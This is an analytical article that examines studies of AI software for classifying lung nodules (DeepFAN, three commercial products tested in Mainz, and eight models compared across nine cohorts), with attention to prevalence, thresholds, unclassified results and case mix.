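There was good reason to balance the malignant and benign groups, since twelve radiologists had to read every case twice and, for a given number of cases, groups of similar size usually give the most precise AUC. If the investigators dropped malignant cases at random, the AUC, sensitivity and specificity should be about the same, but all three could have changed if they preferred to keep cases with a clear or typical appearance. The predictive values change either way, because they depend directly on prevalence.

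### The same label at four prevalences

The positive predictive value follows from three numbers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies the trial's sensitivity of 0.950 and specificity of 0.851 to 10,000 nodules at different prevalences. The 1% row roughly matches the prevalence in the Korean health check-ups described earlier.

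| Prevalence | Malignant nodules flagged | Benign nodules flagged | Positive predictive value | Cancers among nodules labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (development hospitals) | 7,410 | 328 | 96% | 17% |
| 52% (trial) | 4,940 | 715 | 87% | 6% |
| 6% (NLST scans) | 570 | 1,401 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 1% (health check-ups) | 95 | 1,475 | 6% | 0.06% |

In the trial, seven out of eight nodules that DeepFAN labelled malignant were malignant. Among people whose nodules are found at a health check-up, about 94% of such labels would be wrong, even if DeepFAN separated benign from malignant nodules as well as it did in the trial.

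The first row matters for the patients most like those in the trial. A surgeon might want to use DeepFAN to avoid operating on benign nodules. In the trial, the software correctly labelled 189 of the 222 benign nodules but also labelled 12 malignant ones benign, so 6% of the nodules with a benign label were cancers. In a hospital where 78% of the nodules sent for surgery are malignant, that share would be 17%. Removing the surplus cancers from the trial therefore made a benign label look safer than it would be in the development hospitals.

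The positive predictive value measured on the NLST scans was 0.356, somewhat higher than the 0.29 in the table. The table's calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but they were different on the NLST scans. With the sensitivity and specificity measured on those scans, the formula gives 0.36, which matches the measured value. At a prevalence of 1%, even these figures give a positive predictive value of only 8%.

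PUMCH's announcement highlights the negative predictive value of 0.992 on the NLST scans as support for "precise exclusion of benign nodules". But only 6% of those nodules were malignant, so a program that labelled every nodule benign would have a negative predictive value of 0.94. Of the nodules DeepFAN labelled benign, 0.8% were malignant, which is a useful reduction from 6%. DeepFAN also labelled about 119 of the 1,071 malignant nodules benign. The average remaining risk is close to the 1% at which the Fleischner Society recommends routine follow-up, so it does not by itself justify omitting another scan.

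### A threshold set where four in five nodules were malignant

DeepFAN's threshold is the one that gave the highest F1 score in the validation set, where 962 nodules were malignant and 254 benign. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so when most nodules are malignant, a program can score well without recognising any benign ones. A program that labelled every nodule malignant would have an F1 of 0.88 in the validation set, 0.68 in the trial and 0.11 on the NLST scans.

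The formula also determines how likely a nodule must be to be malignant for flagging it to raise F1. The denominator is the number of flagged nodules plus the number of malignant ones. Flagging one more nodule adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the nodule is malignant. On average, F1 therefore rises only if the nodule's chance of being malignant is more than half the current F1. DeepFAN's F1 was 0.93 on the internal test set, which had a similar mix of nodules to the validation set, so the threshold that maximizes F1 is a risk of about 47%.

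This 47% applies to patients like those in the validation set, where the odds of malignancy were about 3.8 to 1. On the NLST scans the odds were about 1 to 16, or 60 times lower. If a nodule's appearance is equally strong evidence in both groups, a nodule with a 47% risk in the validation set would have a risk of about 1.5% in the NLST, and 0.2% where only 1% of nodules are malignant. That assumption is only approximately true, but the risk would clearly be much lower. A risk of 1.5% would fit category 3 of Lung-RADS, for which the next step is another CT in six months. A doctor who sees such a nodule labelled "malignant" could easily do far more than order a follow-up CT.

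A hospital could choose a different threshold or adjust the probabilities to its own patients, but it would first need to know how well the probabilities match observed cancer rates. The preprint lists the AUC, accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, F1 and error rates as its measures, and does not report calibration or net benefit. The trial also did not test the probabilities in use, because readers saw only a label. The study therefore does not show how DeepFAN would fit into a guideline that acts at a risk of 10%.

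### Results by nodule type and size

Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression to find which visible features were associated with a malignant label from DeepFAN. Compared with a solid nodule of the same size, location and outline, a part-solid nodule had 30 times the odds of receiving that label (95% confidence interval 15 to 60), and a ground-glass nodule had 18 times the odds (8 to 40). Spiculation multiplied the odds by 4.7, and each additional millimetre of diameter multiplied them by 1.11.

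If a solid nodule had a 20% chance of being labelled malignant (odds of 0.25), an otherwise identical part-solid nodule would have an 88% chance (odds of 7.5), and a ground-glass nodule would have an 82% chance.

This is partly due to the patients in the trial, where 79% of the part-solid nodules were malignant, compared with 49% of the ground-glass and 31% of the solid ones. Ranking the nodules by type alone, in that order, gives an AUC of 0.73, which is higher than the unaided readers' average. The order is easy to choose with hindsight, but the AUC shows how informative type was among these patients.

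DeepFAN's labels were more strongly associated with nodule type than the diagnoses were. Before adjustment for other features, the odds of a malignant label were 17.5 times as high for part-solid nodules as for solid ones, while the odds of a malignant diagnosis were 8.3 times as high. The table shows where the resulting errors occurred. Its counts of flagged nodules, and of malignant nodules by size, were calculated from the published rates.

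| Nodules | Malignant | AUC | Malignant nodules flagged | Benign nodules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 59 of 192 (31%) | 0.977 | 52 of 59 | 5 of 133 |
| Part-solid | 132 of 168 (79%) | 0.919 | 131 of 132 | 17 of 36 |
| Ground-glass | 50 of 103 (49%) | 0.905 | 46 of 50 | 11 of 53 |
| 4 to 10 mm | 68 of 170 (40%) | 0.933 | 61 of 68 | 13 of 102 |
| Over 10 to 20 mm | 124 of 219 (57%) | 0.946 | 119 of 124 | 19 of 95 |
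| Over 20 to 30 mm | 49 of 74 (66%) | 0.998 | 49 of 49 | 1 of 25 |

DeepFAN labelled 148 of the 168 part-solid nodules malignant. It missed only one cancer among them but flagged nearly half of the benign ones. Among solid nodules, it raised few false alarms but missed seven cancers, out of 12 missed in the whole trial. The overall specificity of 85% is therefore too high for part-solid nodules and too low for solid ones.

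The software performed worst on the nodules where readers most needed help. On the 63 nodules that fewer than a third of the unaided readers classified correctly, its AUC was 0.644 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.78).

The results from Dalian look quite different. The classifier there, made by 12 Sigma, identified 90% of the malignant nodules but correctly classified only 42 of the 87 benign ones (48%), with an AUC of 0.755. It was right about 81% of the subsolid nodules (part-solid and ground-glass together) and 67% of the solid ones, whereas in the DeepFAN trial accuracy was highest for solid nodules, at 94%. The Dalian classifier also had a higher AUC for nodules of 5 to 10 millimetres (0.778) than for those over 20 millimetres (0.686), while DeepFAN did best on the largest.

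DeepFAN was more accurate on subsolid nodules than on solid ones mostly because a larger share of them were malignant, although Zhang, Shao and colleagues conclude that the system is especially valuable for subsolid nodules. Of the subsolid nodules, 72% were malignant, compared with 60% of the solid ones, so a program that labelled every nodule malignant would have shown an accuracy gap of 12 percentage points. DeepFAN's gap was 14. It correctly classified 21 of 41 benign subsolid nodules and 19 of 44 benign solid ones, which is close to chance for both types. The published counts by type do not quite add up to the totals, so small differences here are not meaningful.

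The two studies used different software, thresholds and hospitals, so their results cannot show which difference caused the reversal. The reversal still rules out any general statement that AI is better at one type of nodule. A hospital that sees mainly ground-glass nodules needs results for ground-glass nodules from the product it intends to use.

### Where benign ends and malignant begins

Pathology settles most diagnoses, but it does not always divide nodules neatly into benign and malignant. Adenocarcinoma, the most common cancer in these cohorts, can develop through several stages, and many persistent ground-glass and part-solid nodules belong to an early one. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-aware radiomics for risk stratification of subsolid pulmonary nodules*, describe the stages:

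- Atypical adenomatous hyperplasia is a growth of abnormal cells that can precede cancer.
- Adenocarcinoma in situ has not invaded the surrounding tissue.
- Minimally invasive adenocarcinoma has an invasive part of at most 5 millimetres.
- Invasive adenocarcinoma has grown further, and its outlook depends on features such as the size of the invasive part and whether it has reached the lymph nodes.

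Adenocarcinoma in situ and minimally invasive adenocarcinoma almost never come back after complete surgical removal. Some of these lesions grow so slowly that a patient may safely wait for years, but others become invasive.

According to Liu and colleagues, studies group these lesions differently. Some put adenocarcinoma in situ with the precursor and contrast both with anything invasive. Others class adenocarcinoma in situ and minimally invasive adenocarcinoma together as less dangerous. *Predicting pathological subtypes of pure ground-glass nodules using Swin Transformer deep learning model* trains a network to separate three classes: the two non-invasive lesions together, minimally invasive adenocarcinoma, and invasive adenocarcinoma.

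Zhang, Shao and colleagues counted all of these lesions as malignant, including the precursor. They also report how their classifier labelled each subtype, so the results can be recalculated with a different definition of malignant. The table treats squamous cell and mucinous cancers as invasive throughout.

| Counted as malignant | Malignant nodules | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
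|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages, including the precursor (as published) | 173 | 90% | 48% | 78% |
| Minimally invasive and invasive cancers | 134 | 90% | 36% | 60% |
| Invasive cancers only | 114 | 89% | 32% | 50% |

The classifier flagged 36 of the 39 lesions that were not yet invasive. These count as correct detections in the published analysis. If the purpose is to find cancers that have begun to invade, they are false positives, and the positive predictive value falls from 78% to 60%.

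Either definition can be reasonable, depending on the decision. A doctor who wants to know whether a faint nodule is likely to be a passing infection would want the software to flag adenocarcinoma in situ, but a doctor deciding whether to operate now or scan again in a year might not, because a classifier should help to prevent operations for lesions that would have stayed harmless. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that models trained to predict invasion may not be suitable for deciding whether a patient can remain under surveillance.

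The DeepFAN investigators determined malignancy according to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), and the preprint gives no further detail. The ICD-10 lists in situ tumours separately from both malignant and benign ones, so a reader cannot tell whether the trial counted adenocarcinoma in situ as malignant or benign. The trial's benign group included 53 ground-glass and 36 part-solid nodules. If many of these were early lesions, DeepFAN had the hard task of telling one stage of the same disease from another. If most were scars and inflammation, and the early lesions counted as malignant, a high sensitivity partly means that the software found lesions that were not yet invasive cancer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a later version could include a separate premalignant category.

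### Tests beyond the surgical mix

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring pathology may have skewed the sample towards suspicious nodules. They cite DeepFAN's results on nodules of 4 to 10 millimetres, on ground-glass nodules and on the NLST scans as evidence that it works more widely.

The first two come from the trial itself, so they are subject to the same selection. In the trial, 40% of the nodules of 4 to 10 millimetres were malignant, whereas the expected risk under Lung-RADS is no more than about 2% for solid nodules under 8 millimetres on a first scan. Surgeons had decided to remove the trial's small nodules despite their size, so an AUC of 0.933 on them is weak evidence of performance on the small nodules that radiologists see every day. The same applies to ground-glass nodules. In the trial, 49% of them were malignant, whereas in I-ELCAP only 3.1% of the people with a pure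 ground-glass nodule had lung cancer.

The NLST test is much better evidence. It covered 7,934 patients and included benign nodules that doctors had followed instead of removing. DeepFAN's AUC was 0.943, almost the same as in the trial, although the nodules were smaller, the patients were American and the scans were low-dose. When the researchers left out the ground-glass nodules to allow a comparison with earlier work, the AUC was 0.949. The Mayo and Brock models, which rely heavily on diameter, reached 0.852 and 0.856 on the same nodules. DeepFAN evidently extracts more from a scan than these models do, but only a test on nodules of similar size could show how much of its AUC comes from diameter.

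The comparison with and without ground-glass nodules also gives a rough idea of how DeepFAN handled them in screening. Specificity was 89.7% with them and 91.6% without them. The counts imply that the software flagged between one in six and one in five of the benign ground-glass nodules, about twice its rate for other benign nodules. The range is wide because the supplement's figures for the set without ground-glass nodules are not fully consistent. Only about 3% of the ground-glass nodules were malignant, so most of those it flagged were false alarms. One would expect this from software trained on surgical patients, in whom ground-glass nodules are often cancerous.

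The test on NLST scans still leaves out patients with incidental nodules, the group named in the study's title. The NLST screened current and former smokers, and everyone in the DeepFAN trial had had surgery. Someone with an incidental nodule may never have smoked and will probably not need an operation. Zhu and colleagues call for a prospective study. It could measure how often DeepFAN's labels are right for the patients it is meant to serve if it enrolled them when doctors first found their nodules and followed them all, whether or not they had surgery.

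## Three products in Mainz: nodules the software did not classify

DeepFAN labelled every nodule in its trial benign or malignant, but software installed in a hospital often leaves some nodules unclassified. It can miss a nodule, find it but return no score, or return an intermediate output, which is neither benign nor malignant. If a study calculates accuracy only from the nodules that were classified, a product can look more accurate than it would be in use.

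Herber, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence models for pulmonary nodule classification*, tested three commercial products at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. None of the researchers declared a tie to the three vendors. In an abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*, Antonissen and colleagues counted 60 published studies of lung nodule products certified for sale in Europe, of which only 45% were independent of the vendor.

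### From 158 nodules to a definite answer

The researchers searched the hospital's archive for patients who had a CT-guided biopsy or lung surgery between 2018 and 2024. They included 152 patients with 158 nodules of 4 to 30 millimetres, each with a tissue diagnosis. Thirty nodules were benign, 67 were primary lung cancers and 61 were metastases, tumours that had spread from cancers in other organs.

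The products were ADVANCE Chest CT from contextflow, InferRead CT Lung from Infervision and Rayscape Lung CT. Herber and colleagues call them models 1, 2 and 3 but do not say which is which. Each product searches the scan for nodules and sorts them into low, intermediate and high risk. Model 1 gives a score from 0 to 100%, and its vendor counts scores below 19% as benign and above 62% as malignant. Model 2 gives a score from 0 to 1, with cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9. Model 3 gives only the risk category.

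| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 8 | 34 | 25 |
| Detected but not scored | 9 | 10 | 66 |
| Intermediate | 35 | 48 | 61 |
| Benign | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Malignant | 76 | 46 | 5 |
| Definite answer (benign or malignant) | 106 (67%) | 66 (42%) | 6 (4%) |

The article's text gives 60 definite answers for model 2, but its table gives 66, and only 66 fits the published error rates. For model 3, the text gives 122 detected nodules and the table gives 133. Both print the same percentage beside the number, and that percentage matches 133.

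The vendors did not explain why their software left some detected nodules without a score. Model 2 scores only the seven largest nodules it detects, which may be one reason, since a patient with many metastases can have more than seven. Model 3 failed most often, leaving half of the nodules it found without a score. It gave only six definite answers, so the researchers excluded it from the accuracy analysis.

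### Accuracy with and without the missing answers

Among the nodules they classified at the vendors' cut-offs, model 1 missed 22.4% of cancers and called 52.4% of benign nodules malignant, while model 2 missed 25.5% of cancers and called 45.5% of benign nodules malignant. These rates correspond to 76 correct answers out of 106 for model 1 (72%) and 47 out of 66 for model 2 (71%). Of all 158 nodules, however, model 1 classified about 48% correctly and model 2 only about 30%.

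Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this second percentage "effectiveness" and the share of tests with a definite result, shown in the last row of the table above, the "test yield". They also distinguish missing results from valid intermediate ones. A second scan may produce a score where the first attempt failed, but a nodule with an intermediate score will probably get another.

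In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration advises against discarding unclear results. One option it gives is to calculate accuracy twice, counting these results first as positive and then as negative. The next table does this for every nodule without a definite answer, including the undetected ones. The counts are calculated from the published rates and can be off by one for model 1, because the number of nodules it labelled malignant fits 10 false alarms better than 11.

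| Nodules without a definite answer | Model 1 sensitivity | Model 1 specificity | Model 2 sensitivity | Model 2 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 66 of 85 (78%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 41 of 55 (75%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Counted as malignant | 109 of 128 (85%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 114 of 128 (89%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Counted as benign | 66 of 128 (52%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 41 of 128 (32%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

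Model 2's sensitivity ranges from 32% to 89%, depending on how a hospital handles the nodules the software did not classify. The right row depends on what care follows an unclassified result. Shinkins and colleagues describe a CT test for bladder cancer with 15% inconclusive results. The positive predictive value was 99% when those results were excluded. But patients with an inconclusive scan still needed an examination of the bladder under anaesthetic, just like those with a positive scan, and when the researchers counted them as positive, the value fell to 58%.

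For lung nodules, an intermediate output should count as positive because it would usually lead to more tests, and an undetected nodule should count as negative because the software gives no warning about it. The Mainz results can't be recalculated this way because the study does not report the diagnoses of the intermediate nodules separately for each model. It gives only a range of 44% to 89% for the share that were malignant. The upper figure matches 54 of model 3's 61 intermediate nodules. Since 81% of all the nodules in the study were malignant, an intermediate output from model 3 gave a doctor very little information.

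An intermediate category is not a fault in itself, and the American College of Chest Physicians guideline also has a wide middle band. Software that puts hard cases in such a category could be safer than software that classifies every nodule as benign or malignant, provided its definite classifications are reliable. In Mainz they were unreliable. Of the nodules classified as benign, 14 of 20 were malignant for model 2 and 19 of 30 for model 1.

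### Vendors' cut-offs and cut-offs fitted to the test data

The abstract gives a specificity of 66.7% and a false-positive rate of 52.4% for model 1, although the two should add up to 100%. They come from different analyses. The 52.4% is based on the vendor's cut-offs. For the 66.7%, the researchers chose a single cut-off themselves, using the test nodules and their diagnoses. They took the one with the highest Youden index:

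Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

| | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, vendor | below 19% benign, above 62% malignant | 78% | 48% |
| Model 1, fitted | 71% | 53% | 67% |
| Model 2, vendor | below 0.1 benign, above 0.9 malignant | 75% | 55% |
| Model 2, fitted | 0.61 | 70% | 47% |

The article describes sensitivity and specificity as markedly lower at the vendors' cut-offs, but in the supplement by Herber and colleagues, three of the four whole-sample figures are higher at those cut-offs. Either way, the comparison isn't fair, because the vendors' rows exclude nodules for which the software gave no definite answer.

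A fitted cut-off overstates the software's performance because it is chosen as the best of many candidates for those particular nodules. The best Youden indices in Mainz were 0.20 and 0.17. By a standard approximation, random scores for 128 malignant and 30 benign nodules would reach 0.17 about one time in four. Fitted cut-offs are also unstable. Model 1's was 71% in the whole sample and 28% for nodules of 5 to 8 millimetres. Among those small nodules, it was 6% for telling benign nodules from primary cancers and 17% for telling them from metastases, so a doctor would have to know the diagnosis to choose between these two cut-offs.

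The AUC, which needs no cut-off, was 0.63 for model 1 and 0.57 for model 2. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the sample size, are roughly 0.53 to 0.73 and 0.46 to 0.68. But these AUCs may reflect more than how well the models ranked the nodules. Model 2's published sensitivity and specificity at its fitted cut-off imply that 106 nodules scored above 0.61, but the software gave only 94 nodules a score of 0.1 or more. The analysis must therefore have treated at least 12 unscored nodules as if they had high scores. Model 1's figures show the same problem on a smaller scale. Herber and colleagues do not explain what value they assigned to these nodules, and a different choice could have changed both AUCs.

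### Small nodules called benign, large ones malignant

The researchers analysed the 33 nodules of 5 to 8 millimetres separately because doctors find these especially hard to assess. Ten were benign, ten were primary cancers and 13 were metastases. The AUC was 0.77 for model 1 and 0.48 for model 2. Model 1's specificity at its fitted cut-off was 100%, but this was calculated from only ten benign nodules, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to 69%.

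At the vendors' cut-offs, the errors depended heavily on size. The counts again follow from the published rates.

| | Cancers called benign, model 1 | Cancers called benign, model 2 | Benign nodules called malignant, model 1 | Benign nodules called malignant, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 mm | 11 of 15 | 10 of 12 | none | none |
| 9 to 30 mm | 6 of 68 | 4 of 43 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 7 |

Both products mostly classified small nodules as benign and large ones as malignant. A rule that used only size, classifying every nodule of 9 millimetres or more as malignant, would have flagged 103 of the 128 malignant nodules and 20 of the 30 benign ones. Its AUC would have been 0.57, the same as model 2's.

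This tendency makes sense in ordinary practice, where most nodules under 8 millimetres are harmless. It fails in a group of small nodules that doctors had already selected for surgery or biopsy, 70% of which were malignant. Software that analyses only the image cannot take into account the doctors' reasons for selecting them.

### How far the conclusion holds

Herber and colleagues conclude that the products are not ready for standalone use. Their data support this, but the conclusion is modest because the products are not meant to work alone. England's health service uses such software only alongside healthcare professionals, according to *Information about the technologies* from NICE, which evaluates medical technologies for the service. The study did not test radiologists using the software, so it cannot show whether those in Mainz would have done better or worse with it.

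The specificity figures are based on very few nodules. Model 2's false-positive rate of 45.5% represents five of 11 benign nodules (95% confidence interval 17% to 77%). As in the DeepFAN trial, all the benign nodules had looked suspicious enough for an invasive procedure, which tends to lower specificity. *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, a study from Heidelberg, also accepted two years of follow-up as proof that a nodule was benign, so it could include nodules that nobody had sampled.

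Metastases made up 48% of the malignant nodules. They are often rounder and smoother than primary lung cancers, which the products were mainly trained to recognise, but this can explain only some of the products' failures. Metastases cannot have caused the false alarms, which concern benign nodules only. They also do not account for the missed cancers among small nodules. Model 1 called five of seven primary cancers and six of eight metastases benign, and model 2 called all five primary cancers and five of seven metastases benign. Among the larger nodules with a definite answer, the products missed only about 9% of all malignant ones. Metastases may still have contributed to the undetected, unscored and intermediate nodules, which the study does not break down by type of cancer.

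Whether metastases belong in the test depends on the product's intended use. contextflow (2026) advertises its nodule detection and tracking for "oncology monitoring" as well as for screening and incidental nodules, and oncology patients are the most likely to have metastases. According to a summary published by the FDA (2026), the validation of a rival product, Optellum, excluded patients with cancer in the previous five years to avoid metastases.

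Thick CT slices may also have made classification harder. The study accepted slices up to 4 millimetres thick, and although the median was 1 millimetre, at least a quarter of the scans had slices of 3 millimetres or more. Each slice averages the tissue across its thickness, so a 6-millimetre nodule may appear on only two or three thick slices, with blurred edges. The evidence that this affected the results is weak. Slice thickness was associated with correct classification for one model in a simple comparison (p = 0.02), but for neither model in the regression (p = 0.60 and 0.23). The abstract also reports better results when patients held their breath (p = 0.03), but the regression table lists that p-value under scanner manufacturer. Hospitals produce thick slices and scans of patients who are breathing, so a product that cannot handle them should at least notify the user when it rejects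 them.

### What a report on such software needs to include

The Mainz study would benefit most from a table with a row for each outcome (undetected, unscored, benign, intermediate and malignant) and a column for each diagnosis. Readers could then recalculate accuracy based on how their own hospital handles intermediate nodules. The FDA recommends accounting for every patient and listing ambiguous results by diagnosis. A few failures may matter little. In another abstract from the European Society of Radiology session, researchers analysed the 1,037 of 1,060 scans that their software had processed successfully, a loss of 2%. But in Mainz, between 33% and 96% of the nodules had no definite answer.

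Researchers should fix the cut-offs before they see the diagnoses, and use the vendor's if the product has them. They can also suggest a cut-off fitted to their own data, but its accuracy then needs testing on other patients.

The report should also state the intended use and give separate results for patients outside it, such as those with metastases if the product is meant only for primary lung cancer. Intended use can be narrow, as with the RevealAI-Lung score, which the FDA cleared in January 2026 for incidental nodules of 6 to 15 millimetres, but not for screening or for use without a radiologist. The company warns that the score is relative, not a percentage risk of cancer, so a doctor cannot compare it with a guideline's 10% threshold.

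Software versions matter because products change. contextflow (2024) announced in May 2024 that it had added the RevealAI-Lung score to ADVANCE Chest CT, which until then had not assessed malignancy. Herber and colleagues list the version of each product they tested but do not report which results came from which product, so a hospital that owns one of the three cannot tell whether its software returned a definite result for 67% of the nodules or 4%.

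## Eight models in nine cohorts: screening, incidental and biopsied nodules

The low AUCs in Mainz may mean that the products are poor, or that nodules already chosen for biopsy are hard for any software to classify. Testing the same models on patients from several settings can help distinguish these explanations. In a 2025 study, preprinted as *No winners*, Li and colleagues tested eight models in nine cohorts, mostly from the NLST and Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

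### The models and the patients

The Mayo and Brock formulas use clinical facts and a radiologist's description of the nodule. Liao's network and Sybil each analyse a single CT scan. DLSTM and TDViT compare scans taken at different times and account for the time between them. DeepLungScreening (DLS) combines a scan with details such as age and smoking history, and DeepLungIPN (DLI) also uses the nodule's size, its spiculation and a tumour marker in the blood.

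Some of these models were designed to predict cancer within one year and others within six, and cancer is easier to predict over the shorter period. Li and colleagues therefore retrained four of the models (Liao's network, DLSTM, TDViT and DLS) on 5,436 NLST patients to predict a diagnosis within two years. They used the other four as published.

| Cohort | Setting | Patients | With cancer | Mean diameter |
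|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, all | screening | 898 | 17% | 8 mm |
| NLST, nodule of 4 mm or more | screening | 896 | 16% | 8 mm |
| Vanderbilt screening | screening | 882 | 3% | – |
| Vanderbilt repeat scans | screening and incidental | 219 | 17% | – |
| Vanderbilt incidental | incidental | 364 | 65% | 19 mm |
| Pittsburgh | incidental | 117 | 41% | 16 mm |
| DECAMP | incidental | 131 | 49% | 15 mm |
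| Colorado | incidental | 115 | 50% | 18 mm |
| Vanderbilt biopsy | biopsied | 373 | 62% | 22 mm |

The two NLST cohorts differ by only two patients, so the study has eight distinct groups. DECAMP is a consortium of 12 centres that studies lung cancer among military personnel.

Cancer was more common in some of these cohorts than it is in ordinary practice. Fewer than 4% of positive scans in the NLST led to a cancer diagnosis, so the 3% prevalence in Vanderbilt's programme is closer to everyday screening than the 17% in the NLST test group. The four incidental cohorts are further from ordinary practice. Their patients had nodules of 6 to 30 millimetres and had joined research projects that collected blood samples, and about half had cancer. Their results may not apply to a 5-millimetre nodule found on a scan after a fall.

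### Which models led

Li and colleagues had the data to run 47 of the 72 possible combinations of model and cohort. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Cohort | Mayo | Brock | Liao | Sybil | DLSTM | TDViT | DLS | DLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, all | – | – | 0.751 | 0.881 | 0.738 | 0.797 | 0.783 | – |
| NLST, nodule | 0.804 | 0.789 | 0.755 | 0.879 | 0.727 | 0.790 | 0.776 | – |
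| Vanderbilt screening | – | – | 0.723 | 0.779 | – | – | 0.810 | – |
| Vanderbilt repeat scans | – | – | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.711 | 0.773 | – | – |
| Vanderbilt incidental | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.662 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.753 | – | 0.856 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.864 | 0.885 | 0.779 | 0.889 | – | – | – | 0.936 |
| DECAMP | 0.568 | 0.662 | 0.706 | 0.606 | 0.778 | 0.823 | – | 0.742 |
| Colorado | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.660 | 0.764 | – | – | – | 0.851 |
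| Vanderbilt biopsy | 0.621 | 0.497 | 0.621 | 0.623 | – | – | – | – |

According to the abstract, single-scan AI performed well in screening, but only Sybil did, and it had been trained on other patients from the same trial, the NLST. Liao's network came fourth of five in the first NLST cohort and sixth of seven in the second. The decades-old Mayo formula came second among the NLST patients with nodules, ahead of DLSTM, TDViT and DLS, although Li and colleagues write that AI using repeated scans or clinical data outperformed the formulas in every cohort.

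TDViT or DLI performed best in every cohort that included incidental nodules. DLI had an advantage in three of the four cohorts it was tested on because its developers had trained it on them. They used cross-validation, which scores each patient with a version of the model trained on other patients, but those patients came from the same research projects. Pittsburgh was the only cohort new to DLI, and DLI's AUC there was the highest in the study.

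None of the four models tested on biopsied nodules did well, and Brock did no better than chance. The article lists the average diameter of these nodules as 2.2 millimetres, which must mean centimetres. If the same figures went into the Mayo and Brock formulas as millimetres, they would have distorted both results. The two AI models use no manual measurements, but their AUCs were also only 0.62. The models that did best on incidental nodules could not be tested because the biopsy cohort lacked the necessary data.

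Many of the differences between models are less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. The published 95% interval for the Mayo model's AUC in the Pittsburgh cohort is 0.862 to 0.867, which is implausibly narrow for 48 patients with cancer and 69 without. A standard approximation gives 0.79 to 0.94. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from each cohort and averaged the AUCs, and their interval appears to describe the precision of that average, not how much the AUC might change with different patients.

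Judging by confidence intervals based on the number of patients, DLI's lead over Sybil in Pittsburgh could be due to chance. Sybil's fall from 0.881 in the NLST to 0.779 in Vanderbilt's screening programme, which had only 24 patients with cancer, could also be due to chance, though the article uses it as an example of a model losing accuracy at a new site. Sybil's fall to 0.606 in DECAMP is much too large to be due to chance.

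### Why performance moves

The label "incidental" is a poor predictor of how a model will perform in a cohort, and the details of the cohort matter more. Sybil's AUC ranged from 0.606 to 0.889 across the four incidental cohorts, and the highest value was slightly above its AUC in the NLST.

Screening finds many tiny harmless nodules, so diameter alone separates many of them from cancers. DECAMP matched its malignant and benign nodules by size, which removed this information, and the Mayo model's AUC fell to 0.568 in this cohort. DLSTM and TDViT did better there than in the NLST, probably because matching by size does not remove differences in growth.

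A risk factor's predictive value can also differ between cohorts. Everyone in the NLST had smoked, so smoking status could only separate current from former smokers, whereas 24% of the biopsy cohort had never smoked. A history of cancer was rare in the NLST (5%) but common among the biopsied patients (52%), in whom a new nodule may be a metastasis.

Benign lung diseases vary by region. Histoplasmosis, a fungal infection common around Nashville, leaves granulomas that can resemble cancer on CT. A model trained on patients from a region without histoplasmosis may never have learned to recognise them. The article does not list the benign diagnoses, so readers cannot tell how much these granulomas affected the results.

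Scanning practice also changed. The NLST scans, taken from 2002 to 2009, had slices about 2 millimetres thick, compared with 0.8 millimetres in Vanderbilt's screening programme. Patients do not always have earlier scans. In the Vanderbilt programme, only six patients with cancer had more than one scan, too few to test DLSTM or TDViT.

Earlier scans can also be valuable in screening. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using AI with prior LDCT exams improves lung nodule assessment* (2023), Dutch researchers estimated three-year cancer risk more accurately with software that also used a previous low-dose scan than with single-scan software. But in the NLST cohorts, Sybil, which used one scan, outperformed both repeated-scan models. Sybil was trained on more than twice as many cases, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the earlier scan.

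Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a model developed in the right setting avoids these problems. González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, compared several models in 1,159 participants in a German screening trial. Those derived from the Canadian screening study behind Brock had better discrimination and calibration than those from clinical settings.

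Ye and colleagues consider Mayo most suitable for incidental nodules and referred patients. Li and colleagues' results give little support to this division between incidental and screening nodules. Mayo was slightly ahead of Brock on the NLST screening nodules, and Brock was ahead in three of the four incidental cohorts. *Quantitative CT analysis of lung parenchyma to improve malignancy risk estimation* cites a much larger study of 23,789 people with incidental nodules, in which both formulas were only "acceptable" and tended to overestimate the risk.

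### Telling case mix from a failing model

A model's AUC can fall even if every risk it predicts is still correct. Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 nodules one of three risks, and at each risk level exactly the predicted share turns out to be malignant.

| Predicted risk | Nodules | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |

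The AUC is 0.91, but the same model has an AUC of 0.75 in a clinic that sees only the nodules in the lower two rows. It is lower because the clinic's nodules are more alike, not because the model has become worse.

Researchers can calculate in advance what AUC to expect from such a change. For every pair of patients i and j, they multiply the predicted risk of i by one minus the predicted risk of j, which is the chance that i has cancer and j does not. Then

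expected AUC = (sum over pairs in which i scores higher than j, plus half the sum over ties) / (sum over all pairs)

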